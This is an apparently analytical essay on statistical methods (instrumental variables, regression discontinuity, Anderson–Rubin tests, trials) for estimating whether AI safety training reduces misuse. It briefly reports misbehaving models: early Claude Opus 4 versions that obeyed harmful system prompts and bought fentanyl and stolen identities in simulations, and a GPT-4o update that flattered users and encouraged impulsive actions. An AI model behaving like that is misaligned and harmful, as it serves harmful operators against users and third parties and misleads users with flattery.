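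These figures also mostly don't measure misuse, because a person in distress usually isn't trying to obtain a harmful output. But the October update could have been a useful instrument for studying misuse. In OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 72% to 80% for requests about non-violent crime and from 79% to 91% for exploitative sexual content, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions changed little, from 46% to 44%. One factual test can't rule out other changes in capability, but the two versions may have been unusually close to differing only in safety training. OpenAI compared the versions with each other, but comparing misuse between people who received the update early and those who received it late would have required a staged rollout.

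### Cutoffs in automated moderation

In 2022 Facebook used a classifier to score comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to break its rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If a comment scored above a higher cutoff, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. Comments just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike, so a researcher can compare what happened after each, a method called regression discontinuity.

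The cutoffs didn't settle every case. Facebook might delete a low-scoring comment because someone had reported it, and another system might spare a high-scoring one. When crossing a cutoff makes treatment more likely but not certain, the design is "fuzzy", and being above the cutoff serves as an instrument for treatment. At a cutoff *t*,

effect = [average outcome just above *t* − average outcome just below *t*] / [share treated just above *t* − share treated just below *t*]

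The estimated effect of deletion is the jump in later violations at the cutoff (the reduced form) divided by the jump in the share of comments deleted (the first stage). In an invented example, the share of comments deleted rises from 20% to 70% at the cutoff, and the average number of later violations per author falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Deletion therefore prevents 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 violations per author. This is a local average treatment effect for comments near the cutoff that Facebook deletes only because they cross it.

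In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West applied this to 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults posted from June to August 2022. For each thread or user, they took the first comment scoring within 0.05 of a cutoff and gave more weight to comments closer to the cutoff. They then counted how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted.

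In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion reduced that number by 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.59). Threads just below the cutoff averaged 1.5. The reduction was still 0.88 when the original author's comments were excluded, so other people in the thread evidently behaved differently too. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

Users with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted in the week after a deletion, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the cutoff. They also posted less that week. After 28 days their commenting had roughly recovered, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured.

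If people could tell what score a comment would get, they might reword it to stay just below the cutoff. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used McCrary's test and found no sign of this in the distribution of scores. They also found no jump at the cutoff in people's behaviour before the moderated comment. However, the outcome counts only the violations Facebook acted on, so people who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed.

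A developer could use the same method on a filter that blocks prompts scoring above, say, 0.8. Comparing users whose prompts scored 0.79 and 0.81 would show whether being blocked changes what they ask for next. It wouldn't show the effect of safety training, because the model is the same on both sides of the cutoff, so the first stage for safety effort is zero. The filter's effect also depends on that training. If the model already refuses 95% of the harmful prompts just below the cutoff, blocking similar prompts just above it prevents few harmful outputs.

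A more useful instrument would be a cutoff that determines which model responds. Turley said that ChatGPT switches models message by message, based on content, so simply comparing rerouted messages with others would not separate the effect of the model from differences between the messages. If the system switches when a score passes a cutoff, OpenAI could compare messages just above and below it. The estimate would reflect the effects of every difference between the two models, including reasoning ability, and would apply only to borderline messages.

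Developers might also have a cutoff for retraining. If a company gives extra safety training to any version that refuses less than 90% of test prompts, versions that refuse 89.9% and 90.1% score almost the same, but only the first gets the extra training. But a company has few versions to compare, and its staff can keep adjusting a version until it passes.

### Faults in training

An accident in training has no obvious connection with how many people want to misuse a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes such an accident. Early versions of Opus 4 often obeyed harmful system prompts (top-level instructions from companies that build products on Claude). In simulations, they bought fentanyl and stolen identities on the dark web. Anthropic investigated and found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful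 system prompts.

Anthropic restored the dataset during training. It also made several other changes to its training methods, because it didn't think the omission was the only cause. In one type of test, the system prompt might tell the model to help a medical advice app sell sham products. Early versions almost always complied, while the final version returned to the much lower rate of previous Claude models.

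Anthropic made these repairs before it released Opus 4 in May 2025, so the public never used the faulty versions. The omission may have changed how the model behaved in tests, but it couldn't have changed public misuse, so there is no reduced form to estimate. The tests don't isolate the effect of the dataset either, because Anthropic also made the other changes. The evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against deploying it. Anthropic attributed Apollo's findings largely, but not entirely, to the problem with system prompts, and had no results from the same tests for the final version.

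OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that did reach users. An update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

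OpenAI rolled back the update because the model flattered users, not because misuse had risen, which makes the timing promising. On the day of the rollback, some users presumably had the old version while others had the new one. If users switched in an arbitrary order, OpenAI could compare the two groups' conversations. But the update combined changes to memory, user feedback and the freshness of the data, any of which might affect misuse. It had also passed OpenAI's safety checks, which focused on direct harm by malicious users, so its effect on refusals may have been close to zero.

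If a developer accidentally released a model with too little safety training, people who wanted harmful outputs might hurry to try it once they heard about the fault. A researcher would then mistakenly count their requests as an effect of the missing training. Data from the days before the fault became public would give a better estimate.

### Full servers and outages

Companies that use several AI models often have a gateway, software that decides which model answers each request. When one model reaches its capacity limit, the gateway may use another. A tutorial by freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, uses these limits as an instrument in a simulation of 50,000 users. In the simulation, a premium model raises the chance of completing a task by 6 percentage points, but the gateway tends to send it harder tasks, which fail more often. A plain regression therefore gives an estimate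 of only 3.3 points. The premium model is unavailable for a random 15% of requests, and using this as the instrument gives an estimate of 5.99 points.

The compliers are the 32% of all requests that the gateway would send to the premium model if that model had room, which matches the first stage. They are harder than average, so the estimate may not apply to every request. The tutorial mistakenly treats every request that hit the limit as a complier, though many of those would have gone to the cheaper model anyway.

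In a study of safety training, the gateway would switch between a strict model and a lax one. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 conversations contain a harmful request, and the strict model fulfils 10% of these requests while the lax one fulfils 30%. Switching to the lax model then raises the number of fulfilled harmful requests from 2 to 6 per 100,000 conversations. As with rollouts, the whole increase can be attributed to the difference in safety training only if the two models differ in no other way.

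Real capacity limits aren't random, because servers fill up when many people use them. If a craze like the one on Grok fills the servers and doubles harmful requests to 40, the lax model produces 12 misuses. Comparing busy with quiet periods then gives an increase of 10 misuses, two and a half times the true effect. Comparing requests from the few minutes before and after the strict model fills up would reduce this error, as long as the mix of requests doesn't change as quickly. According to the tutorial, frequent switching can also affect users' satisfaction and make them retry, which violates the exclusion restriction.

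Routing faults avoid some of these problems because they can occur outside busy periods. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping bugs at Anthropic, one of which misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August 2025. Anthropic said that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the problems users reported. It stated in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had deployed mitigations for the bugs by 12 September. But these bugs made Claude's answers worse without changing its safety training. Worse answers may be less useful to criminals, so a fall in successful misuse during the fault would be weak evidence about refusals.

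A complete outage makes users switch to other developers or go without AI. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers and used outages at AI companies to study automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 0.67 of its usual level (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). Programs already in use kept trading. The estimate is reduced-form because the blockchain doesn't record which traders use AI.

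Wu's registry also shows that outages can depend on demand. Among disruptions at AI developers with a stated cause, 19% came from too much traffic and 27% from a failure at a cloud provider. Cloud failures are less likely to depend on what AI users are doing, but 95% of developers' status reports give no cause, so a researcher usually can't select only the outages that cloud failures caused. Wu checked that the release of trading programs wasn't already changing in the six hours before an outage, and that cloud failures on the same day didn't explain the result. A researcher studying misuse could check whether harmful requests rose in the six hours before an outage.

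For safety training, outages are most useful for measuring displacement. If a strict developer's service fails and harmful requests to a laxer competitor rise, researchers could use the competitor's records to estimate how many people switch and see what they obtain. The registry is public, but the competitor would have to supply the conversations. People who switch because a service is down may also differ from people who switch because it has refused them.

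### Blocking by country

In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, mainly over privacy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere before and after the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the results as showing that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their work in the short period studied. The authority wasn't reacting to programmers' output, so the timing of the ban was plausibly independent of it.

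X's block of January 2026 applied only where revealing pictures of real people were illegal. According to Kapoor, X announced it four days after the first country blocked Grok. The block was a response to misuse, so its date isn't independent of misuse and can't be an instrument.

Comparing the countries the block covered with those it didn't can mislead, even though many of the covered countries' laws were older than the scandal, because the craze may have been larger in some countries than in others. Suppose a country with a ban has 50 misuses per 100,000 conversations, a country without one has 20, and both rates would fall by 60% as the craze fades. The rates fall by 30 and 12, so a comparison would suggest that the block prevented 18 misuses per 100,000 conversations even if it did nothing. Comparing percentage changes would fix this example, but not one where the craze faded faster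 in one country.

Users can evade such a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. X's records would then place their misuse in that country, which would again exaggerate the effect. There appear to be no public figures on how many people evaded the block. Payment or past location records might reveal some of them, but only X has those.

Even perfect enforcement would identify only the effect of blocking a feature, not that of safety training.

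### Past misuse, scandals and rivals' releases

Some events that clearly change safety effort still fail as instruments. Like last month's safety effort, past misuse fails because its causes often persist. A public scandal fails because it usually begins with misuse, and because it attracts curious users and prompts closer monitoring.

A rival's release is a poor instrument for safety training, even though another company chose the date, because it adds to deployment pressure and gives people another model to misuse. Suppose a developer responds to the release by cutting 1 unit of safety training, which adds 3 misuses per 100,000 conversations, while users who leave for the rival take 5 with them. Misuse falls by 2 as training falls by 1, so a unit of training appears to cause 2 misuses when it actually prevents 3. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses changes in OpenAI's prices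 and models as supply shocks. It compares unverified reviews, which people are more likely to write with AI, with verified ones in a seven-day window around each change. Because a release can affect fake reviews directly, it can't be an instrument for the effect of safety training on them.

The table ranks the candidates by how close they come to estimating the effect of safety training on misuse.

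| Candidate | What it identifies | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Effect of the new version on users who get it early | Capability changes along with safety training |
| Cutoff for switching models | Difference between two models for borderline messages | The models differ in more than safety training |
| Switching when servers are full | Difference between two models for rerouted requests | Misuse changes in busy periods |
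| Training fault that reaches users | Effect of the faulty version | Several changes at once, and publicity |
| Outage | Effect of losing one developer's service, including displacement | Heavy demand can cause the outage |
| Filter cutoff | Effect of the filter near its cutoff | Safety training doesn't change |
| Blocking by country | Effect of restricting a feature | Response to misuse, and evasion |
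| Training fault repaired before release | At most, a change in test results | No public use of the faulty version |
| Past misuse, scandals and rivals' releases | No separate effect of safety training | Direct links with misuse |

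## Weak instruments, few developers and partly failed exclusion

Even a staged rollout, the most promising of those candidates, might change refusal rates by only a few percentage points, and a law would divide perhaps a dozen developers into exposed and exempt. Either would probably also affect misuse by some route other than training. These problems make each other worse because 2SLS divides by the first stage, and dividing by a small number magnifies both random error and the bias from those other routes.

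### Why a small first stage causes trouble

An instrument is weak if its effect on safety effort is small compared with the random error in the estimate of that effect. In the earlier invented example, a rule raised refusal rates by 10 percentage points and cut misuse by 3 per 100,000 conversations, or 0.3 per point. If the estimated first stage has a standard error of 2 points, it will mostly fall between 6 and 14 points, and dividing −3 by those numbers gives −0.5 and about −0.2. If the rule instead raised refusals by only 2 points and cut misuse by 0.6, the true ratio would still be −0.3. But with the same standard error, the estimated first stage could easily be 0.5 or −1, which would make the ratio −1.2 or +0.6.

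Weak instruments also bias the 2SLS estimate toward the slope of a plain regression. In any finite sample, the exposed developers will by chance have slightly more or fewer surges in misuse than the exempt ones. If developers respond to surges with more training, this chance difference also creates a difference in training, which 2SLS can't distinguish from the effect of the rule. When the rule has no effect on training, the first-stage difference in training is due entirely to chance, and the median estimate equals the slope of the plain regression.

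The results can mislead, as a study of schooling and wages showed. In 1991 Angrist and the economist Alan Krueger used men's quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling, because school-attendance laws kept those born later in the year in school longer. Some versions used 180 instruments, combining quarter of birth with other variables. Krueger later suggested replacing the real quarters with random ones. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) reports that the random quarters produced estimates and standard errors much like the real ones.

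### The rule of 10 and its critics

Researchers usually measure an instrument's strength by the first-stage *F* statistic. With a single instrument, *F* is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, then squared. The strong version of the invented rule has an *F* of (10/2)² = 25, and the weak version has an *F* of (2/2)² = 1.

The common advice that *F* should exceed 10 goes back to Staiger and Stock's *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments* (1997). Standard theory assumes that *F* grows without limit as the sample grows, but Staiger and Stock worked out what happens if *F* stays small however large the sample is. With more than a few instruments, the bias of 2SLS is roughly the bias of a plain regression divided by the average *F*, so an average *F* of 10 leaves about a tenth of that bias. For the responsive developers in the two-equation model, where the true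 effect is −0.5, a plain regression gives +0.5 if the instruments explain almost none of the variation in effort. The 2SLS estimate would be near −0.4 with an average *F* of 10 and near zero with an average *F* of 2.

Staiger and Stock reanalysed the schooling data for 329,509 men born in the 1930s. With three instruments, *F* was 31 and an extra year of school appeared to raise wages by 9.9%. With 30 instruments, *F* fell to 5 and, despite the large sample, the estimate fell to 8.1%, closer to the plain regression's 6.3%.

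An *F* above 10 limits bias, but it doesn't guarantee that a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect 95% of the time. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, working paper 2020, journal article 2022) calculates how far coverage can fall with one instrument. If researchers trust the usual interval whenever *F* exceeds 10, and otherwise conclude nothing, the interval may contain the true effect only 88.7% of the time. To reach 95%, they must either raise the threshold to 104.7 or keep it at 10 and extend the interval by 3.43 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

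Lee and colleagues then rechecked 57 articles from the *American Economic Review*. About half of the results that had passed the usual tests lost their statistical significance under either correction. Another correction, *tF*, widens the interval by an amount that depends on *F*. The interval extends 4.92 standard errors on each side of the estimate when *F* is 6.25, and 2.16 when *F* is 49. Almost four-fifths of the results remained significant under *tF*.

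Angrist and Kolesár reply that these corrections guard against a worst case that economists rarely meet. Coverage also depends on the correlation between the unobserved causes of the outcome and the part of the treatment that the instrument doesn't explain. At any *F*, the usual interval has at least its stated coverage if the absolute value of this correlation is below 0.565, and it covers the truth at least 90% of the time if the value is below 0.76. The correlation never exceeded 0.47 in three well-known studies of schooling, family size and class size.

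The reassurance applies only partly to safety training. In the two-equation model, the correlation is −0.47 for the hurried developers but 0.71 for the responsive ones. If only misuse, deployment pressure and the instrument affected the responsive developers' training, the correlation would be 0.95. A company's safety training may depend heavily on how much misuse it has just seen, whereas years of schooling vary for many reasons unrelated to wages.

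In *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, Keane and Neal are more pessimistic than either side. They report that the standard error tends to be too small in the samples where the estimate is closest to the biased plain regression estimate, even when *F* is in the thousands. Angrist and Kolesár don't dispute the pattern, but they judge an interval by how often it contains the truth across all samples.

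Dropping studies because *F* is below 10 makes matters worse, since those that remain include ones in which chance exaggerated the first stage. Andrews, Stock and Sun simulated this in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*, using estimates from published articles. Tests that should have rejected a true value 5% of the time did so up to 35% of the time without screening, and over 70% of the time when only simulations with an *F* above 10 were kept. Angrist and Kolesár found, however, that keeping only estimates whose first stage has the expected sign roughly halves the median bias. This requires knowing the sign in advance, and a rule might lower refusal rates if its paperwork takes small companies' staff away from safety training.

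### The Anderson–Rubin test

A test that the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin published in 1949 avoids dividing by the first stage. For the invented rule, it works as follows:

1. Choose a possible effect of training, such as −0.5 misuses per point.
2. Subtract what that effect would explain from each developer's change in misuse. Exposed developers raised refusals by 15 points on average and their misuse fell by 6, so −6 − (−0.5 × 15) = +1.5 is left. For exempt developers, −3 − (−0.5 × 5) = −0.5 is left.
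3. Compare the two groups. If the instrument is valid and the effect really is −0.5, what is left should differ only by chance. Here it differs by 2.
4. Reject −0.5 if the difference is too large for chance, and repeat for every other possible effect. The values that survive make up the confidence interval.

In symbols, let *r* be the reduced form and *π* the first stage. The test of a possible effect *β*₀ divides *r* − *β*₀*π* by its standard error, which is

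√[var(*r*) − 2*β*₀cov(*r*, *π*) + *β*₀²var(*π*)]

Suppose the standard errors are 1 for the reduced form and 2 for the first stage, and the two estimates are uncorrelated. For *β*₀ = −0.5, the test statistic is 2/√(1 + 0.25 × 4) = 1.41, which is below 1.96, so the test does not reject −0.5. For *β*₀ = 0, the statistic is −3/1 = −3, so the test rejects the hypothesis that training has no effect.

| First stage | Reduced form | Usual 95% interval | Anderson–Rubin 95% interval |
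|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | −0.53 to −0.07 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.44 to 0.84 | Every value |
| 2 | −3 | −4.60 to 1.60 | Below −0.33 or above 1.38 |

The infinite interval in the middle row is appropriate, because the data don't show that the rule changed refusals. In the bottom row, misuse clearly fell at the exposed developers, but the data don't show whether refusals rose or fell. A slight rise would mean that each point of increase prevented a lot of misuse, while a fall would mean that training causes misuse. The test can therefore exclude only effects near zero.

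Andrews and colleagues recommend reporting the Anderson–Rubin interval for any study with one instrument, regardless of its *F*. In 32 published estimates where both intervals were finite, the Anderson–Rubin interval was 56.5% longer on average, but there was almost no difference among those with an *F* above 50. Testing whether training has zero effect is the same as testing whether the rule changed misuse (the reduced form), so a researcher who can't detect such a change can't use the rule to show that training works.

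### Many conversations, few developers

The Anderson–Rubin test still needs a correct standard error, and a law that applies to whole companies makes one hard to obtain. Suppose that a rule covers 5 of 12 developers, and that misuse at each changes for unrelated reasons, such as a new feature, with a standard deviation of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations. Labelling a sample of conversations adds a random error of 0.5 at each developer. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

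√[(1.7² + 0.5²) × (1/5 + 1/7)] = 1.04

Labelling every conversation would remove the 0.5 and reduce the standard error to 1.00. A billion more conversations wouldn't reduce it further, because they would come from the same 12 companies. Software that treats each conversation as a separate observation would leave out the 1.7 and report a standard error of 0.29 or less. Researchers therefore "cluster" by developer, which allows conversations from the same company to be correlated. But clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few clusters.

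Studies of protest have run into the same confusion. They use rain as an instrument for crowd size, since people stay at home when it rains. A blog post, *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), argues that neighbouring places get rain together, so one study's 2,758 observations were equivalent to more like 5 or 10 independent ones.

### Counting the possible assignments

A permutation test compares the actual result with the results the researcher would have got if the rule had covered other developers, so it needs no standard error. For each of the 792 ways to choose 5 developers out of 12, the researcher calculates the difference in misuse between the chosen five and the other seven. If the five that the rule actually covered show the largest fall of the 792, the one-sided *p*-value is 1/792, or about 0.001. Running the same procedure on what is left in step 2 of the Anderson–Rubin test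 gives a *p*-value for any possible effect.

If 2 of 6 developers are exposed, there are only 15 possible pairs. The one-sided *p*-value therefore can't be lower than 1/15, or about 0.067, even if misuse vanished at the two exposed developers and rose sharply at the other four. A 95% interval from this test would always include every possible effect. Exposing 3 of the 6 would give 20 possible choices and a smallest *p*-value of 0.05.

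These calculations assume exchangeability, meaning that every group of five developers was equally likely to be the exposed one. A lottery would ensure this, but laws seldom do. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers with large training runs and large revenues, so small companies had no chance of being in the exposed group. Suppose misuse was already falling faster at the five largest developers because they were improving their account checks. That difference alone would rank them first out of the 792 groups and give a *p*-value of 0.001, even if the law did nothing.

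Researchers who use rain as an instrument can look up what other weather was plausible. *Historical Weather Reveals Bigger Uncertainty in Rainfall's Effect on Turnout* treats 73 years of American weather as the set of patterns that might have occurred on an election day, and suggests that conventional methods may understate the uncertainty. Researchers have no such archive of the laws California might have passed, but they can ask how much unequal assignment would matter. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) does this by limiting how strong an unmeasured influence could be and reporting the range of permutation *p*-values consistent with that limit. If the range ran from 0.001 to 0.3, the apparent certainty would depend on assuming exchangeability.

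### The bias from a direct effect

Let *d* be the effect of exposure on misuse by every route except safety training. If each unit of training changes misuse by *β*, then

reduced form = *βπ* + *d*

and dividing by the first stage *π* gives

estimate = *β* + *d*/*π*

The bias is therefore *d* divided by the first stage. If account bans prevented 1 of the 3 misuses in the invented example, *d* is −1. With a first stage of 10 points, the bias is −0.1, so the true effect is −0.2. If the first stage were only 2 points and the bans were the same, the bias would be −0.5 and the estimate would be −0.7, which is 3.5 times the true effect.

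David Card's study of schooling and wages, which used growing up near a college as an instrument for schooling, shows how much a small direct effect of the instrument can change an estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables*, report that men who grew up near a college had 0.32 more years of education and 4.2% higher earnings, which implies that each year of education raised wages by 13.2%. A plain regression gave 7.5%. Places with colleges may also have better schools. If better schools alone raised wages by 1%, that would account for 0.01/0.32, or about 3 of the 13.2 percentage points.

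If direct effects are common, weaker instruments should tend to give more exaggerated estimates. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* replicated 67 studies and found that most 2SLS estimates were larger than the plain regression estimates. In observational studies, the gap was wider when the instrument was weaker, but studies with experimentally assigned instruments didn't show this pattern. Real differences in effects between groups could explain some of the gap, but they give less reason to expect observational and experimental studies to differ in this way.

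### How large a violation would overturn the result

Nobody can prove that *d* is zero, but a researcher can report how the conclusion changes if it isn't. In a method that Conley, Hansen and Rossi proposed in 2012, the researcher chooses a plausible range for *d*, subtracts each value from the reduced form, and recalculates the confidence interval. The final interval is the union of these intervals. The researcher can also weight some values of *d* more than others, which narrows the interval if the weights are sensible.

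In the strong version of the invented rule, the reduced form is −3 and the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from −0.61 to −0.10. If side effects might have prevented up to 2 misuses per 100,000, *d* lies between −2 and 0. At *d* = −2, the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.10, so the combined interval runs from −0.61 to 0.10 and includes zero. The smallest violation that brings zero into the interval is *d* = −1.04, because the remaining fall in misuse is then 1.96 standard errors. Readers can use what they know about the law to judge whether a violation that large is plausible. For example, the result is fairly secure if they estimate from the developers' logs that account bans prevented about 0.2 misuses per 100,000, but not if 1.5 is plausible.

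The weakness of this approach is that *d* combines many influences. New bans may reduce misuse, publicity about the law may increase it, and large developers may have been on a different trend anyway. Few people have a clear idea of the total. Cinelli and Hazlett instead ask how strongly omitted factors would have to be related to both exposure and misuse. Let *R*²*ₘ* be the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in misuse that the omitted factors account for, and *R*²*z* the same share for exposure. The resulting bias in the reduced form is

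√[*R*²*ₘ* × *R*²*z*/(1 − *R*²*z*)] × (spread of misuse/spread of exposure)

where each spread is the standard deviation left after accounting for the other variables in the regression.

The "robustness value" is the smallest share that would overturn the result if it applied to both. To find the share *q* that reduces an estimate to zero, solve

*q*/√(1 − *q*) = |*t*|/√degrees of freedom

where *t* is the reduced form divided by its standard error. With 12 developers there are 10 degrees of freedom, and with *t* = −3 the right side is 0.95, so *q* is 60%. If the omitted factors explained all the remaining variation in misuse, they would need to explain 47% of the variation in exposure, a figure that Cinelli and Hazlett call the "extreme robustness value". Losing statistical significance would take less in both cases.

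A robustness value of 60% may not be enough if a law covers only the largest developers, because size and related factors could then explain more than 60% of exposure. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore show how to calculate the worst bias from omitted factors that are, say, no more than twice as strong as a measured one, such as revenue. A large sample doesn't protect against this bias. With about 1,000 developers, the same *t* of −3 would have a robustness value of only 9%, because a much weaker influence could produce it.

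Researchers seldom use these methods. Cinelli and Hazlett found that 1 of 27 papers using instrumental variables in the 2020 *American Economic Review* reported a formal analysis of sensitivity to unobserved variables. *Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (Yen, 2026) extends the approach to the local average treatment effect. In data from an American job-training experiment, the estimated benefit was robust to plausible omitted variables for women but not for men.

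### What the available checks can miss

Sensitivity analysis shows how large a violation would have to be to matter, while other checks look for signs that one occurred. Besides testing for parallel trends, a researcher can pretend that the deadline fell on other dates, as Di Tella and Schargrodsky did with the police guards, and see how often an "effect" appears. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) did something similar for Norwegian elections, using rain on days when nobody was voting. It found that when rainfall and the outcome both follow regional trends, standard tests can reject a true null hypothesis in up to 99% of simulations.

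Tests with false deadlines can't detect a side effect that begins at the real deadline, such as a new account check introduced the same week. They may also miss a difference in trends. If the standard error is 1, as in the example with 12 developers, and misuse was already falling by 1 per 100,000 more in the exposed group than in the exempt group, the researcher would detect the difference only about one time in six. That difference would bias the estimate by −0.1 per point, as much as the account bans did.

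Harm categories that the rule doesn't cover can also help reveal effects of the rule that don't come from safety training. If a law concerns intimate images but fraud also falls at the exposed developers, the cause may be account bans, or the training may have made models refuse other requests too. Auditing refusals of fraud requests would help separate these explanations. Finding no change in fraud wouldn't rule out effects from other measures, because a new filter for intimate images would reduce only the misuse that the law targets.

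The supplement to *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* describes a zero-first-stage test, which uses cases where the instrument can't change the treatment. Some developers might already refuse nearly every prohibited request, so a law couldn't raise their refusal rates. Any effect of the law on their misuse must then come from other routes. If misuse falls by 1 per 100,000 at these developers relative to similar exempt ones, the researcher can estimate *d* as −1 and correct the main result to (−3 + 1)/10 = −0.2. But developers that refuse nearly everything probably also ban accounts diligently. The law may change nothing at these developers while causing many bans at those that refuse less. The test would then give *d* = 0 when the relevant value was −1.

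Overidentification tests, which need at least two instruments, miss side effects that grow in proportion to the first stage. Suppose one law raises refusals by 10 points and prevents 1 misuse through bans, and a weaker law raises them by 5 points and prevents 0.5. If the true effect of training is −0.2 per point, both laws give an estimate of −0.3. Staiger and Stock warn that the tests may also miss small violations that bias the two estimates differently. With the standard errors used above and independent errors in the two studies, the estimates would have to differ by about 0.5 per point for the test to detect a problem, which is more than the whole effect of training.

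Finding no evidence that an instrument violates exclusion in one way doesn't rule out other violations. Economists who used rain as an instrument for economic growth in studies of civil war worried that rain might also stop armies from moving, but found that it had no effect on the extent of usable roads. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog called this suggestive but not definitive. In Zambia, heavy rain can cut off whole districts for months, and bad weather also makes it hard for large groups to gather.

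### What rainfall studies reveal about deadlines

Rain is about as close to random as an instrument gets, and no government chooses it in response to misuse, crime or war. But researchers have used weather to study the effects of so many things that their studies cast doubt on one another, because an effect of rain found in one study may violate exclusion in another. If rain reduces farm income, keeps voters at home and shrinks protests, researchers who use rain to estimate the effect of income on election results have to justify assuming that it didn't also affect those results through turnout and protests.

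Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, turned this into a method. He searched 289 studies for variables that researchers had linked to weather and counted 194 potential exclusion violations. An earlier version of the paper, which the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses, counted 137. These violations are only potential because the variable must also affect a study's outcome, and many of the 194 will be irrelevant to any one question. But in a sensitivity analysis, Mellon found that many were large enough to overturn published results.

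A researcher planning to use an AI deadline as an instrument can do the same search. Other researchers may use 2 August 2026, when the EU began enforcing its duties for AI models, to study how regulation affects prices, release dates or the number of features companies offer in Europe. Each significant first stage in those studies would be evidence that the deadline can affect misuse without going through training. For example, fewer people have the newest model if its release is delayed, and withdrawing features removes ways to misuse it. The literature on AI regulation is young, so finding no such studies would be only weak evidence that exclusion holds. It is better to start with the text of the law, because legislators usually intend to change several things at once.

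The search also provides numbers for the sensitivity analysis. Suppose a study of account bans implies that the deadline prevented 0.6 misuses per 100,000 through bans, and a study of withdrawn features implies that it prevented another 0.7 through withdrawals. The total is *d* = −1.3, which is larger in size than the −1.04 that the invented result could withstand. Training would still be the best explanation for the remaining fall of 1.7, but with a standard error of 1, the researcher could no longer rule out that training had no effect.

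## Experiments and bounds when no instrument is credible

A developer that controls which model each user gets can assign models at random, so it doesn't need a law or an accident to change safety training. Outsiders, who can't do this, have to combine laboratory tests with assumptions about how people behave, or use statistical methods that replace the instrument with other assumptions.

### A trial with two versions

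Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model that are identical except that one gets an extra round of safety training. The developer randomly assigns each account one version and keeps filters, bans and prices the same for everyone. It then labels a random sample of conversations from each group, without telling the labellers which version produced them. Any difference in misuse larger than chance would explain is an effect of the extra training, including its effect on how many harmful requests people make.

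A trial also avoids the problem of having only a dozen developers, since a large company has millions of accounts. But it needs as many conversations as a before-and-after comparison. Detecting a fall of one fifth from 80 misuses per 100,000 conversations takes about 440,000 conversations per group at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims about AI, which would raise the number to about 750,000.

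Even that may be too few if a handful of people cause much of the misuse. In the March sample of Grok conversations, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. If those nine had equal shares and a trial put six in one group and three in the other, the second group would have about 12% less misuse before the training had any effect. About half of all random assignments would be at least that uneven. The developer can reduce this risk by sorting accounts into levels of past misuse and randomising within each level.

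The groups can also affect each other. As in a staged rollout, refused users may switch to a second account, and someone who finds a jailbreak may post it where both groups can read it. Assigning accounts to groups by company or payment card would reduce account switching but not the sharing of jailbreaks.

### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

Many business customers choose which version they use, so a developer may be able to encourage a change but not impose it. In an encouragement design, the developer could make the new version the default for a random half of these customers and let any of them switch. Suppose the new version then handles 80% of conversations in that half and 20% in the other, and misuse is 1.8 per 100,000 lower in the half with the new default. Dividing this effect of assignment, −1.8, by the difference in use, 0.6, gives −3. This is the local average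 treatment effect of using the new version, with assignment as the instrument.

The guidelines recommend making the effect of assignment the main result and reporting the effect of use separately. They concern trials that give people access to AI, but the distinction matters as much for safety training. A developer deciding whether to change the default needs the effect of assignment, −1.8. The effect of use, −3, might be more useful for deciding whether to withdraw the old version, but it covers only conversations whose version changed because of the default. Customers who want harmful outputs are the most likely to switch back, so the trial provides little evidence about what they would do if the old version disappeared. Comparing customers by the version they actually used would be worse, because abusers avoid the new version and that alone would make it look safer.

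### The objection to withholding safeguards

The obvious objection to a trial is that the control group gets a model the developer suspects is more dangerous. If the extra training prevents 16 misuses per 100,000 conversations, a control group of 750,000 conversations will include 120 misuses that the new version would have prevented. The guidelines require informed consent from participants, but the victims, such as the woman in a photograph, may never have used the model, and a user can't consent for them. Telling users that the trial concerns misuse would also change what they ask for.

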